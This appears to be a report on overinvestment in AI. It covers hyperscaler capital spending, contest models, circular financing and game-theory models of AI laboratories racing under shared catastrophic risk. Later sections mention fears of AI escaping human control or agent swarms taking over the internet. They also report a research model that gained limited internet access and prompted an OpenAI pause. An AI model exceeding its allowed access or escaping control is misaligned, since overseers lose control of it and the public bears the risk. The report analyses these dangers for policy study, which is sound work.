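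Developing a new fighter with other European countries would reduce France's need to export, because the partners would split the fixed cost and buy the aircraft themselves. France and Germany tried this, but in the first half of 2026 their leaders agreed to halt the joint fighter. France is now discussing with Dassault whether to build a demonstrator for its next combat aircraft alone or with other partners. If it develops the fighter alone, it will again face a very large fixed cost with a small home market, so it will need foreign buyers for that aircraft too.

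## The spending race among American cloud and AI companies

Private companies are paying for most of the data centers behind American AI, whereas governments paid for the weapons in the earlier cases. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook) together expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. That is more than five times what the Pentagon expects to pay to develop and build the Sentinel missile. Because the builders are companies, the main test of whether they are overbuilding is whether the spending earns a profit, rather than whether security requires it.

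### What the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, and hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers. The table compares the four largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025 with their plans for 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) tracked through the year in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
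|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft (calendar years) | $118 billion | more than $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $412 billion | more than $640 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

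The totals come to roughly 1.3 percent of US economic output in 2025 and 2.3 percent in 2026. Some of the money goes to data centers abroad or to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. But the totals leave out Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders.

In *Financing the AI boom*, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, put American spending on data centers and factories for computer equipment at about 1 percent of output in mid-2025 (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). This spending had risen only half as much as technology investment did during the 1990s internet boom. That comparison is now out of date, because the four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than they had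 a year earlier.

None of the four has given a dollar figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. S&P Global Ratings forecasts more than $1.3 trillion for the four plus Oracle and SpaceX, according to Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects $1.5 trillion from nine companies, four of them Chinese (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

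Some of the growth in spending covers higher prices rather than extra computing power. When Meta raised its 2026 spending plan in the spring, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed most of the increase to more expensive components, especially memory chips (InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026)).

The companies have also committed to spending in later years. Alphabet's latest filing lists $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. These total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Fortune reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments in a November 2026 filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue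 at that rate. Adding the two companies' totals would probably count some machines twice, because Anthropic rents computing from Google.

### The fear of investing too little

Executives have often justified the spending by arguing that investing too little or too slowly is riskier than investing too much. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that investing too little was by far the bigger risk, since Alphabet could find other uses for spare data centers. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, conceded that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" that could not be postponed.

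Alphabet has a search business to protect as well as a new AI business to win. Google Search and related services bring in about $250 billion a year. Their growth slowed from 17 percent to 12 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and investors worry that AI assistants are replacing search. If a rival's assistant took a fifth of that business, Alphabet would lose about $50 billion in annual revenue. The Sun Malaysia's 2025 commentary *AI investment bubble inflated by trio of dilemmas* applied similar reasoning to cloud computing, where a company that stops investing risks losing customers to those that continue.

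A company may build capacity because it fears losing business, but as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out, that capacity still destroys value if it earns too little. Executives may also have personal reasons to prefer a larger company, and shareholders have limited power over some of them. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders control most of those at Alphabet, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote them to stop the spending.

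Companies that sell chips, memory or cooling equipment benefit from the spending race because they get paid when a data center is built, whether or not it later makes a profit. Shipyards and armor makers were in the same position during the Anglo-German naval race.

### How a contest leads to overspending

Economists call a competition a contest if every participant pays its costs but only one or a few win the prize. In the standard model, a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the prize is worth V, one company spends x, and its rivals together spend R. The company's expected profit is then

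V · x/(x + R) − x

An extra dollar raises the company's expected winnings by V · R/(x + R)². The company should keep spending until the extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar. If there are n equal companies, the rivals' total R is (n − 1)x and everyone's total is nx, so the condition becomes

V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n²

With four companies and a prize of $1,000 billion, each company spends 1,000 × 3/16 = $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $250 billion, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. Total spending would be $500 billion with two companies and $900 billion with ten. The formula also works if the companies divide the market in proportion to their spending.

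The four companies would all gain by spending less. If they agreed to spend a tenth as much, $18.75 billion each, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected profit of about $231 billion. But a company that broke the agreement and spent $181 billion would have a 76 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of $582 billion, so each has a reason to cheat, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Competition law also generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to build.

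In the standard contest, how much a company should spend depends on what it expects its rivals to spend. If they together spent $1,000 billion or more, it would do best to spend nothing, because even its first dollar would bring in a dollar or less. A race can therefore push some companies out. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, slightly overstates the case by calling heavy investment the dominant choice for any large company, meaning the best choice whatever its rivals do.

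### When spending enlarges the prize

In the standard contest, the winner gets $1,000 billion whether the companies spend a lot or a little, so every dollar beyond the minimum is wasted. Spending on data centers is different because companies can sell more AI services if they have more computing power.

Suppose the four companies share the revenue from AI in proportion to their spending, and that total spending of X billion dollars brings in 40√X billion dollars of revenue. Quadrupling total spending then doubles the revenue.

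| | Best for the four companies together | Outcome when they compete |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $400 billion | $1,225 billion |
| Revenue to share | $800 billion | $1,400 billion |
| Combined profit | $400 billion | $175 billion |

When total spending is $400 billion, one more dollar raises the industry's revenue by exactly one dollar, so the companies as a group have no reason to spend more. But the company that spends it receives $1.75. It gets a quarter of the new revenue and takes $1.50 of existing revenue from the others because its market share grows. The others lose a net 75 cents between them. Each company therefore keeps spending, and together they spend about three times as much as would be most profitable for the group. They still make some profit here, and they provide more AI services than they would as a group.

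Those extra services may benefit everyone else. Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) argues that AI companies capture only part of the value they create, because much of it spreads through the economy, so private companies would invest too little on their own. In the example, suppose each dollar of revenue comes with another dollar of benefit that customers and the public don't pay for. The best total for society would then be $1,600 billion, more than the $1,225 billion that competition produces. Competition would produce the best total if the unpaid benefit were 75 cents per dollar of revenue. If the benefit is smaller, the companies build too much for society, and if it is larger, they build too little.

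Nobody knows the real figure. AI also imposes costs on outsiders, such as higher electricity prices, which reduce the benefit that companies provide without being paid for it. Competition for customers is a good reason to expect companies to overspend by their own standards, but a weaker reason to think society would want less computing power.

### A model of the AI investment race

*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), adds time, debt and the possibility of failure to this kind of contest. Companies compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Each can commit money early to gain a head start. They invest before they know how productive AI will be, and they pay partly with borrowed money and partly through deals in which they own shares in one another.

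Each company counts revenue taken from rivals as a gain, but society gains nothing when revenue changes hands. The companies therefore invest more than AI's benefit to society justifies. If AI then earns less than they hoped, those with large debts have to sell equipment. Prices would fall sharply, because many companies would be selling at once and AI hardware has few other uses. The resulting losses grow with the amount of debt.

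The model is calibrated with company accounts and disclosed deals, meaning that its numbers are chosen so that it resembles the real world. On cautious assumptions, this gives investment of around 1.5 times the efficient level. At that ratio, about $490 billion of the four companies' planned investment for 2026 would be efficient and the other $240 billion or so excessive.

The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that price cuts bring in fewer new purchases. Extra computing power then mostly pushes prices down, and more of each company's gain comes from its rivals. At that ratio, only about $240 billion of the spending in 2026 would be efficient.

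A larger boom may lead to a deeper bust. Rushing to commit early, with debt and shared ownership, also makes a bust more likely, and the boom can last only if AI proves very productive. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses an earlier version of the model to compare two scenarios. In the first, AI earns its full expected revenue. In the second, its productivity is half as high and some of the financing deals collapse. The industry's surplus after investment and interest shrinks as investment rises, and it can become negative in the second scenario.

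These estimates deserve some weight, because the model's central assumption matches what executives say about the danger of falling behind. But calibrating the model does not test it, since the estimates would be much the same if the companies were investing for another reason, such as a well-founded forecast of demand. The estimates also depend heavily on how customers will respond to lower prices, which nobody can yet measure for services that don't exist. If AI computing remains a business with several comparable sellers, companies have less to gain from a head start, so the model probably overstates the excess.

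### Circular financing and debt

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier. Chip makers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI laboratories or smaller cloud companies, which promise to buy chips or computing from these investors for several years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two main groups: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic.

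Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and it owns part of the laboratory. In effect, it has paid for its stake with computing that cost it $6 billion. This may be a good investment, but none of the revenue has come from outside customers yet. If the laboratory can sell its models, its own revenue will eventually pay for the computing. If not, the cloud company's sales will fall and its stake will lose value when the money runs out.

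The totals that commentators quote for such deals are unreliable. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed contracts from announcements, letters of intent and totals compiled by analysts. Figures of more than $800 billion for the "circular web" combine firm and tentative promises. A company usually has to honor or renegotiate a signed contract, but a letter of intent may never lead to a purchase.

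These companies used to pay for most of their investment from profits, but more recently they have also turned to debt. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, lending to AI-related companies by private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, rose from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. The funds charged AI companies about the same interest rates as other borrowers. The economists found this hard to reconcile with the very high prices of AI shares. Either lenders were underestimating the risk of AI investments or shareholders were expecting too much from them.

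Some borrowing does not appear as debt in a company's accounts. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they create obligations much like debt but keep them mostly off the company's books. They also spread the risk to insurers and private credit funds. Rungcharoenkitkul analyzed these connections and found that one company's failure could spread to others, especially if a few companies are at the center of most deals.

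### Are data centers full or idle?

The strongest evidence against overbuilding is that cloud companies are selling their computing as fast as they can install it. Google Cloud's revenue grew 63 percent year over year in the first quarter of 2026 and 82 percent in the second (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In the third quarter, Google Cloud increased its revenue by 103 percent, to $30.7 billion, and more than tripled its operating profit (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48 percent. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft did lower its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers delivered late.

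Customers have also placed orders well in advance. Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to $462 billion. That spring, the investment bank Jefferies told clients that demand exceeded supply and prices were rising. Prices help check what executives say, since a glut should lower the hourly price of renting a chip.

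Backlog is weaker evidence than revenue. An order from an AI laboratory counts the same as one from a hospital, although the laboratory may depend on its investors, including the cloud company itself, to pay for it. The shortage also reflects demand only at today's prices. If AI laboratories sell their services below cost, some of that demand may disappear when prices rise. A shortage can even cause a glut. The BIS points out that companies respond to shortages by signing long contracts for future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

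Investors have become more doubtful. On October 29, 2026, Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13 percent, and the company lost about $500 billion of market value. The day before, it had reported doubled cloud revenue but also weak earnings and slower advertising growth. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after it reported its results.

The companies are running short of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. S&P does not expect the six companies it follows to return to positive cash flow until 2029. This doesn't by itself show overbuilding, because any company that spends more on building than it earns will run short of cash,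 even if its new buildings will be full.

Lenders had also become more cautious by mid-2026, when the BIS reported a rise in the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt. But the strongest companies could still borrow easily. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes in the third quarter and $12.4 billion by issuing shares, while holding $265 billion in cash and securities. Tighter lending would affect smaller cloud companies and builders first.

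Meta is harder to judge because it uses most of its computing itself and has no large cloud business to show what outsiders would pay. Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that Meta could offer computing to other companies if it built too much. Doing so would suggest that Meta had overestimated its own needs, but if other companies paid a good price, it would also suggest that the industry as a whole was still short of computing.

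### The fiber-optic glut

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers could use. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year, when it was doubling roughly once a year. As with the missile gap, a bad forecast led to a build-up, but here the companies selling the new capacity helped spread the forecast. Engineers also learned to send many more signals through each fiber, which multiplied capacity further. Prices collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

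AI could suffer from the same combination of slower demand and better technology. Meta expects Muse, its AI product, to cost less than a tenth as much to run within a year. If each task then needs a tenth as much computing, people will have to use Muse ten times as much to keep the same machines busy. They may well do so, since people often use a service more when it becomes cheaper, but that is a large increase.

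Most of the new fiber laid by telecommunications companies had carried no traffic by the time of the crash, whereas cloud companies say they are turning customers away. They also have large profits from other businesses, which many of the telecommunications companies lacked.

A third difference is that chips lose their value within years, while fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, which makes a mistake in AI more costly. Much of the cable the companies laid in the 1990s still carries traffic, as Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math* points out. The original investors lost their money, but later internet companies got cheap connections. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure, to last about six years. The rest goes to data centers, with expected lives of seven to 40 years, so perhaps a third of the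 investment could be useful to a later owner.

### Shareholders, society and timing

People who call the spending excessive may mean that shareholders will lose money, that society would benefit from less of it, or that the companies are building too early. Each of these can be true without the others. The fiber boom, for example, was bad for shareholders but may have been good for society.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* tests year by year whether an investment pays off for shareholders, spreading the equipment's cost evenly over its useful life. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10 percent annual return, the first year's revenue must cover $33 billion in depreciation and a $20 billion return, or $53 billion before running costs. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was about $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier, an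 increase equal to $62 billion a year.

Alphabet could therefore plausibly make a profit, though not comfortably. The remaining $9 billion would have to pay for power, staff and maintenance, and even larger spending is due in 2027. Some of the new equipment also serves Search and other products, and some is not yet running, so the equipment may eventually earn more than cloud revenue suggests. Much depends on how long the chips stay useful. If the equipment lasted only three years, the required revenue would be $87 billion before running costs, well above the recent growth. Shareholders of companies with less outside revenue, such as Meta, have more reason to worry.

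Whether society is getting too much computing power is less certain. The BIS report cites studies in which AI saved workers between 20 and 50 percent of their time on particular tasks, but most estimates of the extra productivity growth across the whole economy are below 1 percent a year. If the larger benefits arrive, the race could be worthwhile for everyone else even if it disappoints shareholders. But a crash would hurt people outside the industry. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, although other causes may have contributed.

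Building too early is especially risky with chips because they have short useful lives. If demand arrives two years late, a server that lasts six years loses a third of its useful life, while a cable that lasts 30 years loses about 7 percent. Cloud companies are short of computing capacity now, so they probably did not build their existing data centers too early. The contracts for later years are riskier because Alphabet and Anthropic have promised to pay for computing before they know how much their customers will want or how efficient the next models will be.

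## The race between AI laboratories to build more capable models

A company that builds too many data centers mainly risks its shareholders' money. Laboratories that train AI models in them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, may put everyone at risk, since their own leaders think a sufficiently capable system could escape human control. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said "I would prefer that" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). If they meant it, their laboratories are developing AI faster than they would if they chose a pace together, and the difference is one measure of excess speed.

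### Preemption and a loss that everyone shares

Preemption means moving early because waiting lets a rival take the prize. Companies often gain by delaying a risky investment they can't undo, because they learn more in the meantime. Fear of coming second can outweigh that gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why even a large danger may not restore caution if everyone suffers the loss.

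Tan's model has two players, which it treats as states, though the same reasoning could apply to companies. They compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability p. If it is not safe, both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. If the winner takes the whole prize, their expected payoffs are

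Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better than following whenever pV is larger than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and the system has an even chance of being safe. The leader expects to lose 60 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each player would rather lead. If D doubles to 400, they expect to lose 160 and 200, and leading is still better by 40. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, the region covers every prize V between 20 and 220 when D is 200, and between 20 and 420 when D is 400. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow either player, and it widens the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss.

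Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 220, and that threshold would rise with D.

A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 percent, going first reduces its expected loss by 20 when D, the loss from an unsafe system, is 200. That reduction is larger than the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

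Sharing the prize would help because coming second would matter less. In the example where D is 200, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives about 48 percent of the prize. Tan also proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause.

The cancellation depends on comparing only leading and following. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 60 or 100. A player rushes only because it assumes its rival is about to deploy anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. In the model, pausing serves each state's own interest if losing control would be harmful enough. When the states are nearly level and fear their rival's victory more than catastrophe, both race. In other cases, both prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone.

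### Racing for a prize with a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the risk of catastrophe. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. The model assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it.

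As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the danger rises. The main result is that past a critical market size, the expected value of AGI to the firm that achieves it turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

The table illustrates this with numbers invented for this report. The prize is worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, including those that have quit. Each firm that races has an equal chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is 40 percent with two firms and rises as more enter.

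| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value of AGI to the winner | A firm's expected payoff if it races | Its expected payoff if it quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | $6 billion | −$29 billion | −$40 billion |
| 4 | 52% | −$4 billion | −$40 billion | −$47 billion |
| 5 | 56% | −$12 billion | −$47 billion | −$52 billion |

The critical size here is between three and four firms. With four, even the winner expects to lose $4 billion. But if one firm quits, the other three carry on and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 52 to 47 percent, so the firm that quits gives up its chance of winning and still bears most of the danger. If all four stopped, none would lose anything. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, saying that firms that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway may as well try to win.

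This result complicates proposals to limit the computing power that laboratories can use. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also increase the danger when the industry is above the critical size, but reduce it when the industry is below that size, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical size.

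The effect of adding firms also depends on how the danger arises. An earlier paper, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), assumes that pushing an unsafe activity past some unknown threshold risks catastrophe. In that model, a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Because the two models disagree, neither is a good enough reason to merge laboratories or break them up.

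### Splitting the excess speed into parts

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much faster competing laboratories go and why. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

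A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all three. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. The answer, which the paper calls the racing hurdle, is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

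N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent.

A month's delay reduces a laboratory's expected value by 0.25 percent because any gains come later, and by another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning falls, for a total of 2.75 percent. But slowing one laboratory reduces the danger by only a third as much as slowing all three. A laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if a joint delay would reduce the danger by at least 8.25 percent, three times the laboratory's own loss. Under a common rule, all three slow together and their chances of winning don't change, so a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough.

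The racing hurdle thus has three parts: 0.25 points from discounting, 0.5 points from the danger each laboratory imposes on the others, and 7.5 points from the contest for the prize.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
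| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher when laboratories race than under the common rule, both because they compete for the prize and because they ignore some of the danger they create. The contest's share of this gap depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest first removes 63 points, or about 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory first counts all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives winning three times as much weight as one that counts all of it.

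These numbers depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half of their computing for capability research, then chose κ to produce that result, so the large contest term partly reflects the assumption. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ can produce the assumed race. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 to 10 percent. The survey questions were not specifically about a rapid takeoff, but these results are not a reliable guide for anyone who thinks the risk is that low.

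Gan then applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits each company to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The accord leaves each laboratory's hurdle unchanged, so in the model the race continues at the same pace.

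The accord could still lead companies to spend more on safety. If all three laboratories raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if they didn't also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent in response. The model probably overstates this response because it ignores customers' payments, so the laboratories leave no computing for customers. Real laboratories need that revenue. The model also leaves out how the audits work, and an auditor who found a serious fault might well delay a release.

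Gan's other remedy is for every laboratory to publish its findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### Can rivals hold back without a rule?

Laboratories might restrain themselves if each could see what the others were doing and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

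Suppose that at full speed a firm's progress raises its own profits by 15 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by 2.5 percent. Racing adds 2.5 percentage points to each firm's annual profit growth. If racing also brings a constant risk of disaster above 2.5 percent a year, both firms would do better to hold back together.

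A firm that speeds up secretly gains more, because its rival does not speed up too. Its profits grow 7.5 percentage points a year faster than under restraint. If the yearly risk is above 7.5 percent, speeding up isn't worth the risk even if the rival never finds out. If the risk is between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, restraint can last only if each firm learns of the other's progress quickly enough. Even then, each firm will still race if it expects the other to.

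The size of the danger matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because holding back can persuade a rival to hold back too. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If they learn quickly that a rival has stopped, the race always ends, but if they learn slowly, they may continue until disaster. AI laboratories often keep their strongest models private for some time, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Independent evaluators who could see and report on those models would help.

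### Statements, pauses and a lawsuit in 2026

Leaders of the laboratories called for a slower pace several times in 2026. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

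On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support that day. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, so Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

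Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit dates most of the coordination to September 12 but also cites the July statement as an earlier step. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

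The plaintiffs have a reasonable economic argument, since customers usually lose when competitors agree to delay better products. It is less clear that the companies made such an agreement, because they could publicly support the same proposal without promising to follow it. The plaintiffs would allow one company to slow down alone, but this achieves little in Gan's model. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would bring. A legal requirement would avoid both problems, because it would bind every laboratory without a private agreement.

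OpenAI paused on its own twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 29, during that pause, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which did not require any of them to slow down.

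The pauses show that some delay is possible despite competition. Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of ending humanity, will not deter the race. OpenAI's security failure was much smaller, yet it stopped the company's most advanced training for 11 days. But a short pause does little to weaken a laboratory's position, even in a fierce race. With Gan's numbers, arriving 11 days later would lower a laboratory's odds against a rival by less than 3 percent. OpenAI also had its own reasons to regain control of its models, so the pauses are weak evidence that it would accept a delay of months or years.

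### Do the leaders' warnings serve their companies?

Critics suspect that the companies would benefit from the rules they ask for. When Amodei proposed in June that the government be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. A research center at Fudan University in China argues that Anthropic's emphasis on safety strengthens its market position. Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies, according to Fortune (2026).

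The details of a rule determine who gains. A safety test that costs $20 million per model would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could stop a small competitor. A limit on how fast the most advanced models improve would hurt the leaders more. But if it also applied to companies trying to catch up, it would preserve the leaders' advantage.

Companies may also want common rules without seeking an advantage over anyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that such rules let firms spend more on safety without falling behind. In the example with four firms, each would save $40 billion if all four stopped. A self-interested company could therefore be sincere in asking for a rule that binds everyone.

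Statements by AI laboratory leaders can't alone settle whether they want a slower race. Until the government offers a binding limit, companies that would accept one will keep racing, and so will companies that only say they would. As with arms treaties, support for a specific limit that outsiders could verify would be much better evidence.

### Could the speed be worth the risk?

Society might want the laboratories to go faster even if they would all prefer to slow down together. More capable AI could bring medical treatments and economic growth sooner. Gan's model includes neither these benefits nor the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the laboratories.

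Suppose that society loses 2 percent of the value of safe AI for each year of delay. Gan's common rule takes 51 months longer than the race, so the loss is 8.5 percent. The delay is clearly worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, but not if the race carries a risk of only 5 percent, even if the delay eliminates that risk. This calculation assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing the benefits of AI. If it could also kill people or end civilization, a long delay could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

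The value of winning is also uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate it, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. All the models above that predict a dangerous race assume that being first brings a large advantage. If customers can easily switch to a rival's model a few months later, that advantage is smaller, and a laboratory has less to lose by waiting.

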